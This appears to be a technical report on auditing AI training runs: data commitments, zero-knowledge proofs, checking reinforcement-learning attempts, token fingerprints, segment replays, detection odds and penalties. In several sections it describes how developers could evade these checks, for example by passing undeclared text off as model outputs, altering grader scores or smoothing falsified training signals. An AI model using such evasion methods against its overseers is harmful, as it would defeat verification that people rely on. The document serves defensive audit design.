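Changing the data may remove a hidden signal, but not reliably. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), earlier experiments destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Shuffling preserves these frequencies, so it may not remove the signal in every model.

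The verifier can also look for the trait in the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a student's acquired traits by comparing its LoRA update with directions that represent particular words in the base model. The method works without the training data, so it could suit a verifier that has the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

### Who may read the corpus

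A training corpus is a trade secret and may contain personal data. Sharma gives the example of a bank that suspects a company trained a model on the bank's stolen customer records. To prove this in the ordinary way, the bank would have to show the records to an auditor, which could breach European data protection law.

Reading a sample reveals little, because 3,000 documents are only 0.0003% of a billion-document corpus. Classifiers and list searches need access to the whole corpus, but a program can run the agreed searches on a cluster that both sides trust and report only the totals. Shavit proposed a cluster like this for replays. Inspectors from both sides can read flagged documents inside the facility. Running the searches there can also keep the verifier's list secret, which matters if it contains exploits or customer records.

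Both sides still have to trust the hardware and the program. The reports also leak information, since a verifier without limits on its searches would gradually learn the contents of the corpus. The parties should therefore agree beforehand on the number and type of searches.

### Proving a property without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show a verifier that a statement about its data is true without revealing the data. The developer runs a program on the data, and the program produces a short proof that anyone can check. Making a valid proof of a false statement is practically impossible.

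*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses such proofs to enforce quotas. Tags committed along with each example's source and licence sort the examples into categories. At every step *t*, a list *e*ₜ marks the chosen examples with a 1 and the others with a 0. A table *M* records which category each example belongs to, so *Me*ₜ counts the chosen examples by category. The developer proves that the totals over an epoch stay within the quotas γ:

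$$\sum_{t \in \text{epoch}} M e_t \leq \gamma$$

If two steps each use one general and one medical example, the total is two of each. If the quota for medical examples is one, no valid proof exists, even if both steps used the same medical document. The verifier never learns which documents the run used. In one simulated case, the policy limited medical examples to 5% of an epoch, and an auditor confirmed compliance in under 0.2 seconds without seeing any of them.

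The system proves that the fine-tuning used only committed examples, followed the declared training rules within set rounding limits, and respected the quotas for tagged examples. It does not check whether the tags are correct, so a medical record tagged "general" counts towards the wrong quota and the proof is still valid. The verifier also learns nothing about the data used to train the starting model.

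According to the paper, proving one training step takes 16.8 seconds on a multi-GPU server in the faster of its two main LoRA settings. One pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, so proving them one after another would take about 15 hours. The method is practical only for LoRA and similar kinds of fine-tuning.

Sharma's protocol deals with the bank's problem by proving which training examples also appear in a second private dataset:

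1. The bank publishes a commitment to its records before the training.
2. The company publishes a commitment to its training data, with a separate value for each example.
3. After training, the company proves that each training step correctly used the committed data.
4. The auditor uses each example's value to look it up in the bank's committed set. A zero-knowledge proof shows whether the example is there and reveals nothing else about either dataset.

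In tests on credit-card data, the protocol identified every record that came from the bank's set and raised no false alarms. Each lookup added 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds, so a billion documents would require 20 terabytes and 52 days of computation on one machine. The larger obstacle is the proof of training, which so far covers only two simple statistical models, linear and logistic regression, with up to 23 input features.

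Sharma also acknowledges that the protocol can't yet show that the proof of training and the lookups use the same data. Each relies on a separate commitment to the company's data, and the auditor has to trust that the two match. If they don't, the company could prove that it trained honestly on one dataset and that a different one has no overlap. The lookup also seems to require an exact match, so a record with one altered field would probably count as new.

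*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes extending zero-knowledge proofs to the pretraining of the largest models. The developer would commit to its dataset, starting weights and model design, then publish hashes of intermediate results throughout the run. Taps on the network would independently record the traffic between machines. When an auditor picked a step, the developer would rerun it and prove that the committed data and weights led to the published hashes and the recorded traffic.

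They estimate that a working proof of concept is about 36 months away. They also estimate that, excluding the cost of making the proofs, the system would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of a training run the size of Llama 3.1's 405-billion-weight model. They contrast this cost estimate with an earlier one by Baker and colleagues, that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

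The new figures are projections by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues for a system that nobody has built. The largest part, the overhead of making the computation exactly repeatable, comes from a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. For one common way of dividing a large model among GPUs, existing settings that make the computation repeatable cut communication speed by 64% to 89%, and the estimate assumes that new software will solve this. The researchers list thirteen open problems, and their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that send each token to only some of their weights.

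They include content filtering among the claims such a system should be able to prove. In principle, a developer could prove that every committed document passed an agreed classifier, without revealing the documents. The verifier would no longer need to trust the developer to run the classifier, but would still depend on its accuracy. If the classifier catches 90% of the 250 forbidden documents and the developer removes everything it flags, 25 remain and the proof is still valid.

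## Runs that generate their own training data

Every check described so far needs a dataset that exists before training starts. In reinforcement learning (RL), which developers use to improve language models at tasks such as mathematics and programming, the run produces much of its data as it goes. One round works like this:

1. The training program picks a batch of prompts, for instance mathematics problems.
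2. The current model writes several attempts at each prompt.
3. A grader scores every attempt, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The program updates the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

The scored attempts are the training data, and the next round starts with the updated model. A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same prompt. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, give the formula for an attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly the update pushes towards or away from it:

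$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of attempt *i*. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 attempts get the same score, the model learns practically nothing from that prompt.

### Committing to the recipe and then to each batch

The one-weight model shows why the developer can't commit to this data in advance. Suppose the weight is 2, and in each round the model makes two attempts, its weight minus 1 and its weight plus 1. The grader scores larger numbers higher, and the program trains only on the winner. The first attempts are 1 and 3, and training on 3 moves the weight to 2.5, so the next attempts are 1.5 and 3.5. The example 3.5 did not exist until after the first update, so nobody could have hashed it beforehand.

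Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to online or reinforcement learning, where their defence of uniqueness fails because the data is not known in advance. Computing a new seed for each batch does not solve the problem, because the developer knows the current weights before it declares the batch and could present any text it chose as the model's output.

But the toy run was predictable. The starting weight, the rule for making attempts and the grader together determined every later example. The same would be true of a real run if every calculation were exactly repeatable. The developer can therefore commit to the recipe before training:

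- the starting weights;
- the prompts and the rule for choosing among them;
- the grader, with its answer keys and tests, and any environment in which the model acts, such as a simulated computer;
- the sampling settings, the software and the rule that gives each attempt its random seed;
- the rule for discarding attempts.

The recipe does not fully determine the data, because calculations are noisy. So before training on each batch, the developer must also commit to its attempts and scores and to a hash of the weights that produced each attempt.

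Without a rule for the seeds, a developer could generate a thousand attempts at a prompt and declare only the sixteen it preferred. The model would have written all sixteen, but the selection could still teach the model something undeclared, as the research on hidden traits suggests.

A milder version of this problem came up in INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights that Prime Intellect trained with RL. Volunteers generated the attempts on their own GPUs, and they might have picked easy problems if they could choose their own (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). So the program chose the problems using a seed computed from the volunteer's address, the round and the number of earlier submissions in that round. Prime Intellect's checkers repeated the calculation.

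The INTELLECT-2 run also dropped prompts on which all attempts scored the same, and kept generating until it had a full batch. In an audit, the developer should commit to the dropped attempts too, so that the verifier can confirm that they met the declared rule for dropping and that the developer removed no others.

Liu and Sharma's system already commits to the batch, weights and optimizer state at every update. In their performance tests, it replayed about 1% of updates, and training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 19% longer. They say it works for any self-contained update function, so it could probably cover the update in an RL run. The system currently covers only training, so it would not show where the attempts came from. The practical version also relies on the developer being unable to tamper with an obfuscated program that signs the records.

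### Re-running a round

To check a round, the verifier repeats each step using the recorded inputs.

| Step | What the verifier compares | Substitution it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts | The recorded prompts with those the seed selects | Undeclared or hand-picked prompts |
| Generating attempts | The recorded text with what the declared model would have written | Text from a person or another model, presented as an attempt |
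| Grading | The recorded scores with the declared grader's scores | Altered scores, or a different grader |
| Discarding | The remaining attempts with those the rule keeps | Selection for an undeclared purpose |
| Updating the weights | The recorded weights with the result of a replay | Added or omitted batches, or direct changes to the weights |

A developer can change what a model learns by changing the grader, without changing any text. If the toy grader secretly gave higher scores to smaller numbers, the attempts would still be 1 and 3, but the weight would move to 1.5 instead of 2.5. Re-running a simple grader confirms that it produced the declared scores, and takes little compute because the grader only compares answers or runs tests on a program. Somebody still has to read the grader's code to find out whether it rewards what the developer says it rewards.

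The verifier should check the recorded attempts separately and replay the update on them, with the same kind of tolerance as for any other segment. Using recorded inputs at every step prevents small differences from growing. If the verifier trained on attempts it generated itself, a single different token could change the rest of an attempt, then its score, and then the update.

INTELLECT-2 shows that parts of this are practical during a real run, but its checks were designed to guard against the volunteers rather than the company, which updated the weights on its own cluster. The checks that Jaghouar and colleagues describe therefore cover the prompts and the generated text. For the scores, they only confirm that the values are within set limits, so changing a 0 to a 1 would go undetected. An auditor who distrusts the developer would also have to re-run the grading and the updates.

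### Checking that a model wrote a text

Regenerating the text and comparing it word for word does not work on ordinary hardware, because rounding differences occasionally change which token is most probable, and everything after that token can then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most probable token, and gave 80 different answers.

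The verifier can avoid this by feeding the recorded text into the model in one pass. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the recorded text before it, so a mismatch at one position does not affect the rest. This is also faster than generation, because the hardware can process all the positions at once.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check a model's internal calculations. As the model generates text, the provider records a fingerprint every 32 tokens. Each fingerprint is made from the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, because rounding errors mostly affect small values. It takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the values over the same stretch. The verifier recomputes the values in one pass and compares them with the fingerprints. It rejects the text if, for example, the exponents (which give a number's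 rough size) differ in more than 38 of the 128 places.

Honest generation on different GPUs and software produced at most 28 such differences. When the provider secretly added an instruction to praise tacos, there were at least 67, and when it used a different model, there were at least 125. Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives in their tests. In INTELLECT-2, which used this method, recording the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%, and checking a sample of the submitted attempts typically took less than a minute.

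Karvonen and colleagues point out that a matching fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could take text from anywhere, run the model on it and obtain a valid fingerprint. This is a serious gap for verifying training data, because undeclared documents could pass as the model's own attempts. To detect text from a smaller model, INTELLECT-2 also checked whether too many tokens had a low probability under the declared model.

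The random seed gives a stricter test. To choose a token, many programs add random noise to the model's score for each possible token and take the highest total. If the verifier knows the seed, it knows the noise. Karvonen and colleagues measure how far the recorded token *t* fell short of the winner:

$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

Here ℓ is the model's score, *g* is the noise and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls the amount of randomness. Suppose *T* is 1, "cat" has a score of 2.0 and noise of 0.1, and "dog" has a score of 1.8 and noise of 0.5. The totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so the model should write "dog". If the record has "cat" instead, δ is 0.2, which is too large to be a rounding error.

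In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Text from another source would match much less often, because the chance that the seed selects a given token is the probability the model assigns to it. If the model assigns an average probability of 50% to the tokens of a 300-token document, about 150 will match, compared with at least 294 in a typical honest attempt.

This method needs no fingerprints, so it adds no overhead for the provider. The table shows some of its results for detecting changes subtler than foreign text.

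| Change to the declared set-up | Tokens needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| Model weights rounded to 4 bits | About 300 |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 |
| Some stored intermediate values rounded to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware | Not reliably detected with the standard score |

When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change. Karvonen and colleagues also developed a fingerprint that detects the 4-bit rounding from two tokens, and recommend combining it with the seed test when the stakes are high.

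Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the uncertainty of statistical tests, but they are extremely slow. Ong and colleagues calculate that one published system would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, and another 18 days to check the proof. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes a cryptographic scheme designed for language models and for verifiers with little computing power.

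### How many attempts to check

Generation takes up most of an RL run. INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as much computation for writing attempts as for updating the weights, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from RL training, also reports that generation takes most of the time. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, checking 1% of the attempts would take about 0.8% of the run's computation, and replaying 1% of the updates would take about 0.2%. Neither source shows how much of a frontier developer's total training computation goes to RL.

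The verifier can check each attempt individually, without a long replay. INTELLECT-2 generated 4,096 attempts per round, 16 for each of 256 prompts, which would come to about 4.1 million over 1,000 rounds. If 250 of those were undeclared documents passed off as attempts, a random check of 1% would have a 92% chance of including at least one. In pretraining, a replay with a tolerance would almost certainly miss 250 scattered documents.

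This only works with a strict threshold, because a false positive rate of 1% would mean about 410 false alarms among the 41,000 attempts checked. A strict threshold should still catch documents that match the seed at only half of their tokens. The check would be less reliable for text from a closely related model, to which the declared model may assign high probability. If the developer adds the documents in separate batches instead of presenting them as attempts, only replaying the update can expose them.

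A secret RL run is also harder to find because so much of its work is generation. A cluster that only generates attempts does much the same work as one that serves customers, so it might not be possible to distinguish them with a power sensor. But the cluster would need updated weights regularly. In INTELLECT-2, each new version was 62 gigabytes and took an average of 14 minutes to reach the volunteers. Network taps could detect transfers of this size, although a developer might be able to send smaller updates.

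### Attempts from older weights

Many RL runs generate new attempts while the previous update is still in progress, to keep all the hardware busy. The attempts therefore come from slightly older weights than the ones they are used to update. In INTELLECT-2, the delay was two rounds or more. Jaghouar and colleagues found in smaller experiments that delays of up to four rounds did not slow learning.

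A verifier that assumed the latest weights produced every attempt could wrongly accuse an honest developer. The developer must therefore record which exact weights produced each attempt, and keep those weights, or be able to reproduce them, until the verifier has chosen its sample. At 62 gigabytes per version, storing the weights from 1,000 rounds would take 62 terabytes.

The verifier may also be unable to confirm that the recorded version of the model wrote the attempts. Ong and colleagues say their method has difficulty detecting small weight updates, and weights change only slightly from one round to the next. Karvonen and colleagues did not test their methods on consecutive versions of one model. This uncertainty probably matters little for a claim about data, because versions that are so hard to tell apart would write nearly the same attempts.

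Delays also make the contents of a batch depend on which machines finish first. The verifier cannot recalculate that order, so it has to rely on the record. A developer could drop attempts it did not want and claim they arrived late, which is another reason to make the developer commit to every attempt, including those it never used.

Some ways to speed up generation change what the model tends to write. *What Broke & Why* notes that this matters more in RL than when serving customers, because the RL update assumes that the attempts come from the model being trained. The developer therefore has to declare these methods as part of the recipe. One such method is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens that the large model accepts or rejects. Karvonen and colleagues propose a check, which they have not tested, for one version of speculative decoding. Other versions would need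 their own checks.

### Tools, websites and graders that are models

Many RL tasks let the model use tools. If the tool is a calculator or a program in a sealed environment, the verifier can run it again, although a test that finishes just within its time limit on one machine may fail on another. A website may have changed or disappeared by the time of the audit, so the developer has to record everything it returns during the run. The verifier then treats that record as an input to the next part of the attempt.

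Such a record shows what the model read, but not that the text came from the website, so undeclared text could enter a run this way. Even if the program does not train on the returned text directly, it trains on what the model writes next, which that text influences. Network taps that hash incoming traffic would help, since the recorded page would have to match something that arrived at that time. Alternatively, the developer could limit the run to a saved copy of the web and commit to that copy beforehand.

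Graders can be language models too. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Kim, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) used one, running on separate machines, to decide whether a model's answer was equivalent to the correct one. Re-running such a grader involves the same numerical noise as re-running the trained model, which can change a borderline score. In the earlier example with 4 correct attempts out of 16, regrading one of the correct attempts as wrong would raise the advantage of the other three from 1.73 to 2.08. The verifier should therefore replay the update with the recorded scores and check the grader's output separately, using the same methods as for the attempts.

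The developer also has to commit to the grader's weights and instructions, and for a full audit it has to provide the grader's training transcript. The same requirements apply to a model that generated the data.

### Do memory tests work on these runs?

Nobody appears to have tried Choi and colleagues' memorization delta on an RL run. There is reason to doubt it would work in its usual form, since it relies on a lower loss on fixed text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain that RL has no fixed answer for the model to memorize, because it reinforces whichever of the model's own attempts succeed.

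*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a case in which the reward did not depend on the reference solution. The model's behaviour on the training problems changed, but likelihood-based tests did not get correspondingly better at recognizing those problems. A verifier that measured the loss on reference solutions could therefore wrongly conclude that the run had not used the problems.

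Liu and colleagues test behaviour instead. Their method has the pre-RL model and the finished model each attempt a prompt several times, then measures how much the success rate changed and how far the models' probabilities for the attempts diverged. It reached an AUC of about 0.8 on mathematics problems and about 0.7 on tool use and instruction-following. It needs the pre-RL checkpoint, which a verifier with a transcript would have.

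The test is weakest for prompts that the model could already solve, because under the advantage formula, a prompt on which every attempt succeeds barely changes the model. A developer can train on such a prompt without any detectable effect, so a failed test is poor evidence that the developer skipped it.

Other researchers look for different traces. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) builds a benchmark for such tests by adding half the problems from two mathematics competitions to a larger RL dataset. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) tries its test on several published models, using 300 known training prompts per model. *LaRA* (2026) examines the model's internal values, but compares only 30 training problems per model with 30 problems from a 2026 competition. Because the two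 sets are small and come from different sources, its test may partly be detecting differences between the problems.

All these tests concern prompts, so they can support a claim that the run used a certain problem, but they don't show which attempts the model trained on or how the grader scored them. A verifier that holds the committed attempts could test this more directly by checking whether each update made the high-scoring attempts more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable. This would take much less compute than replaying every update, but it would need calibration on honestly declared runs, because an update also affects similar attempts that were not in the batch.

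## A complete audit worked through with numbers

Choi and colleagues combine their tests into one protocol, which runs checks that need little compute on every segment and replays only a few segments. To illustrate, the audit below applies that protocol to an invented run. The developer trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens. The run took 130,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 130 steps, which gives 1,000 segments of 260 million tokens each. The developer committed to its data before training and sealed its checkpoints afterwards. On the chips from the earlier cluster example, training took about 14,000 chip-hours, so replaying one segment takes about 14 chip-hours.

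### From the final weights to a list of suspects

The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It hashes the released model and compares the result with the last sealed checkpoint. It also checks that each segment starts from the state in which the previous one ended.
2. It hashes the dataset, computes the seed, and derives the data order and the validation set from it.
3. It generates the starting weights from the seed and compares them with the first checkpoint. If they differ, it rejects the transcript at once.
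4. It screens all 1,000 segments, using 1% of each segment's data, and lists those that look suspicious.
5. It adds randomly chosen segments to the list.
6. It replays every segment on the list and compares the results with the recorded checkpoints.
7. It accepts the transcript if all the replays match, and investigates any that do not.

The screening has four tests. The first two, λ and the data-order test, use the memorization measures described earlier. Each segment holds about 127,000 examples of 2,048 tokens, and the verifier samples 1% of them, or about 1,270. The third test checks that the average validation loss changes smoothly from one checkpoint to the next, since a jump may mean that a checkpoint came from another run. The fourth compares weight changes between neighbouring segments.

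Even an honest run will produce some flags. If each of the four tests wrongly flags 0.3% of segments, the verifier will have about 12 flagged segments. Choi and colleagues leave open how best to set the thresholds, but say they should depend on how many replays the verifier can run.

### What the budget buys

Screening takes about 1.3% of the training compute, or 190 chip-hours. Sixty replays take another 6%, or 845 chip-hours. On 64 chips, the whole audit would take about 16 hours.

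These figures leave out calibration. *OVIG* suggests setting the acceptance limits from about five honest segments, and its experiments used ten types of GPU. Replaying five segments on each type would add 5% to the computation for this audit. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the verifier trained its own complete reference model, and verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model once. This is practical for their tiny models but hardly for a large language model. The developer also has to store its checkpoints until the verifier has drawn its sample. At 12 bytes per weight for the weights and the optimizer's averages, 1,000 checkpoints take up 156 terabytes.

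Suppose first that the verifier spends all 60 replays on random segments, and that an altered segment always fails its replay. If the developer added data to 50 segments (5% of the run), the verifier has about a 96% chance of replaying at least one of them. If the developer added data to only three segments, the chance is 17%. To raise it to 95%, the verifier would have to replay 631 segments, or 63% of the run.

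Widespread cheating is much easier to find. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a proposal for auditing fine-tuning, calculates that checking 1% of 1,000 blocks gives about a 65% chance of catching a provider that altered 10% of them.

In the combined protocol, 12 of the 60 replays go to flagged segments, which leaves 48 for random ones. If all the flags are false alarms, the chance of detection falls from 96% to 92% when 50 segments are altered, and from 17% to 14% when three are. But if the screening can detect the alteration, the chance rises steeply. The table shows this for three altered segments, assuming that the screening flags each one independently and that the total number of flags stays at 12.

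| Chance that the screening flags an altered segment | Chance that the audit replays at least one of the three |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 80% | 99% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the screening flags each altered segment independently. If the developer added the same kind of data to all three segments, the screening will probably flag either all of them or none. If those two outcomes are equally likely, the audit would replay an altered segment 57% of the time instead of 89%.

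Xia and colleagues simulated audits of a 1,000-step run with three altered steps. An auditor choosing steps at random had to check 536 to have a 90% chance of selecting at least one altered step. An auditor guided by training signals had to check 98 if the alterations stood out in those signals, and 605 if they left no trace. A developer can also remove the traces by falsifying its records. When Xia and colleagues replaced the reported signals at the altered steps of a 200-step run with smoothed values, the guided auditor needed 92 checks, compared with 74 for random selection.

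Screening therefore does not help when an alteration leaves no trace in the signals, and a small addition to a few segments remains the hard case to detect.

If all 60 replays match, the verifier accepts the transcript, but it should report the result as an upper limit on altered segments. The 48 clean random replays give 95% confidence that fewer than about 6% of the unflagged segments contain an alteration that a replay would detect. As many as 58 segments could still contain one. If undeclared program code made up 5% of each, the model would have trained on about 750 million undeclared tokens.

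### When a replay fails

With 60 replays, a mismatch is quite likely even if the developer is honest. At a false rejection rate of 0.4% per replay, close to the highest rate that *OVIG* reports without its safety margin, the probability of at least one false rejection is

$$1 - 0.996^{60} \approx 0.21$$

A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 developers cheat, each by adding data to 5% of its segments. About 97 of those 100 would have at least one mismatch, but so would about 193 of the 900 honest developers. About two thirds of the developers with a mismatch would be honest.

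The verifier could reduce false accusations by rejecting a transcript only after two mismatches. Honest developers would then fail just 2.4% of the time. But if the developer had altered three segments, the verifier would have only about a 1% chance of replaying two of them. It does better to investigate every mismatch, in roughly this order:

1. **Repeat the replay.** Choi and colleagues recommend replaying the segment several more times to confirm that the results differ from one another by much less than the tolerance. If they lie close together and the recorded checkpoint lies far away, noise is not the explanation. The verifier should fix the number of repeats beforehand, because a borderline segment will pass sooner or later.
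2. **Look for a lasting cause.** Random noise has only a 0.4% chance of producing a second false mismatch. A wrong software version or a badly calibrated tolerance will produce one every time. The verifier should therefore try the original type of GPU and recalibrate the tolerance on similar honest training.
3. **Narrow the interval.** The developer supplies checkpoints from inside the segment, in a sequence that begins and ends with the sealed ones. The verifier replays the first half, and if that matches, it turns to the second. Eight rounds of halving are enough to get from 130 steps to one, and the replays add up to roughly one more segment.
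4. **Demand records.** Logs of the data loader, crashes and restarts may reveal an innocent error, such as a batch that the run used twice after a restart. Network or power records from the same hours can confirm or contradict the developer's account.

Narrowing is simplest when both sides can reproduce each other's arithmetic exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the auditor follows the trainer's log of rounding decisions and hashes its own checkpoints into a Merkle tree. Comparing this tree with the trainer's from the root down finds the first checkpoint that differs. But *OVIG* estimates that this approach needs more than 1,100 times as much storage and data transfer as its own method.

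*OVIG* has a committee replay each sampled segment and decide by majority vote. If each of five members independently has a 0.4% chance of wrongly rejecting a segment, the chance that three or more do so is less than one in a million. The vote doesn't help if they all use the same faulty tolerance.

Suppose one false mismatch in twenty has a lasting cause. Repeating the replays would then reduce the number of honest suspects from 193 to about 10, while nearly all of the cheats would remain. A mismatch that persists is therefore much better grounds for suspicion, but 10 wrongly accused developers would still be too many, so the verifier needs the last two steps before it alleges a breach.

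The outcome should also depend on who caused the problem. In Xia and colleagues' protocol, a fault in the verifier's software makes the audit "inconclusive", while a missing record from the provider leads to rejection. If a missing record also made the audit inconclusive, a provider could avoid rejection by losing the relevant file. Nguyen and colleagues' ledger keeps every run that a scientist submits, along with the verdict, so a later success does not erase an earlier rejection.

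### What each check can and cannot do

The table covers the checks in the protocol and the main ones outside it. Costs are shares of the compute for the invented run.

| Check | Claim it supports | Access it needs | Cost | What it misses | Can replay replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the final weights | The transcript belongs to this model | Final weights and sealed record | Negligible | False records earlier in the run | No |
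| Seed and starting weights | The data came first, and the model had no earlier training | Data or its hashes, first checkpoint | Hashing the dataset | Batches added during the run | No |
| Links between segments | The segments form one run | Sealed record | Negligible | False training inside a segment | No |
| λ | Use and completeness | Checkpoints and 1% of the data | 1.3%, including the two tests below | Undeclared data, small omissions | Yes, in the segments replayed |
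| Data order | The run used examples in their declared segments | The same | Included above | Changes of order within a segment | Yes, in the segments replayed |
| Validation loss | The checkpoints come from one course of training | The same | Included above | Invented checkpoints with a smooth loss curve | Yes, in the segments replayed |
| Weight changes | Exclusivity | Checkpoints | Negligible | Small additions, or similar ones in every segment | Yes, in the segments replayed |
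| Replay | Use, completeness and exclusivity within a segment | Full transcript and suitable hardware | 0.1% per segment | Other segments, changes within the tolerance | – |
| Canaries | Use | Canaries placed beforehand, queries to the model | Negligible | Undeclared data | Partly, but not for a model behind an interface |
| Inspection of the data | Content | Committed data | Staff time, or 0.3% for a small classifier | Rare items, harmful data that looks harmless | No |
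| Chip and network accounting | Exclusivity outside the transcript | Sensors and inspectors at the data center | Depends on the site | Small hidden runs | No |

A verifier that could replay the whole run could drop the four screening tests, which are mainly there to avoid a full replay. It would still need the hashes and the seed, because a replay takes the declared data and starting point as given.

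### Which results can be combined

Suppose two checks each miss an alteration 20% of the time. Both will miss it 4% of the time if they fail for unrelated reasons, but 20% of the time if they fail for the same reason, in which case the second check adds nothing. A verifier should therefore multiply the miss rates only if it has good reason to think the causes are separate. Otherwise, it can safely claim only the lower of the two rates.

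Multiplying the chances of missing a run in each time window can understate the chance of missing it all day. In the power measurements described earlier, the most effective disguise hid up to 13% of runs for a whole day, but treating the day's 288 five-minute windows as independent chances of detection would put that figure near zero. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the windows are not independent, because a run's rhythm and background stayed the same throughout the simulated day.

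Several of the checks in the audit share an assumption in this way:

- λ and the data-order test rely on the same memory effect and many of the same losses. A very low learning rate weakens both, so passing both is little better than passing one.
- The weight-change plot and replay both need the alteration to move the weights noticeably. A tiny addition can escape both.
- All 60 replays use a tolerance from the same calibration. If it is too loose, they can all overlook the same kind of alteration, however randomly the verifier chose the segments.
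- Every replay depends on the developer having sealed its checkpoints before the draw.

Memory tests and replay complement each other better when the developer is suspected of skipping data. The memory test covers every segment but depends on how strongly the model memorizes, while replay covers few segments and depends on the size of hardware noise. Nguyen and colleagues found that gradient statistics and replay complement each other in a similar way. If the scientist reversed the sign of a share *s* of the gradients, one of their statistics was multiplied by (1 − 2*s*)², so reversing 25% left a quarter of the normal value. However, only replay could expose the fabricated runs described earlier.

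Evidence collected independently of the developer, such as readings from network taps and power meters, is especially valuable because it does not rely on the transcript and also covers computing that the developer never declared. Choi and colleagues compare their protocol to inspections of nuclear launchers under the New START arms treaty because it examines a model that a country has already disclosed, whereas finding undisclosed models is a separate task.

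A second auditor also helps if it draws its own segments. With 60 random replays each, two auditors have about a 31% chance of finding at least one of three altered segments, compared with 17% for one auditor. They are also less likely to make the same mistake if they use separately developed software and calibrate their own tolerances. Donaghy and colleagues extend this idea with a plan to divide a whole run among volunteers.

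### Deterrence and its limits

A 17% chance of detection may be enough if the developer has a lot to lose. Xia and colleagues put numbers on the earlier assumption that a developer cheats only if it expects to get away with it. Let *P* be the probability of detection, *G* the developer's gain if it escapes, and Λ its loss if the audit exposes it. Cheating has a negative expected value if

$$(1-P)\,G < P\Lambda \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{\Lambda}{G} > \frac{1-P}{P}$$

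The penalty has to be about 4.9 times the gain if three segments are altered, but only about 4% of the gain if 50 are altered. The calculation assumes that somebody can enforce the penalty and that the developer cares only about its average payoff.

*OVIG* makes the penalty enforceable by having the provider pay a deposit in advance. In its example of a million-step fine-tuning job, the necessary deposit falls as the committee audits more of the run, but the extra computation grows:

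| Share of the run audited | Required deposit | Added computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,436 | 3.1% |
| 5% | $493 | 14.3% |
| 15% | $181 | 42.4% |

False alarms limit how far a large penalty can make up for a small audit. If a single mismatch triggered the penalty, an honest developer would pay it in 21% of audits. With a penalty of 4.9 times the gain from cheating, the developer's expected loss would be slightly more than that gain. Honest companies might then refuse to take part. *OVIG* therefore requires the probability of detection to exceed the rate of false rejection. Investigating each mismatch helps keep the false rejection rate low.

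Audits best deter a developer that would have to cheat repeatedly. If it alters three segments in each of ten runs, and each run gets its own audit, the chance that at least one audit replays an altered segment is about 84%.

It works badly when one successful breach is worth more than any penalty. The condition above is equivalent to *P* > *G* / (*G* + Λ). If the gain *G* is a billion dollars and the largest enforceable fine Λ is 50 million, the probability of detection *P* has to exceed 95%. For three altered segments, that again means replaying more than 63% of the run.

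The timing of the audit matters too, because Xia and colleagues' formula assumes that a developer caught by the audit loses its gain. A state that secretly trained a model on weapons data and used the results before inspectors arrived would keep its gain whatever they found. Even if detection were certain, the state would be deterred only if the penalty were larger than the gain. In such a case, the verifier has to complete the audit before anyone can use the model, and it needs a high chance of finding the breach the first time.
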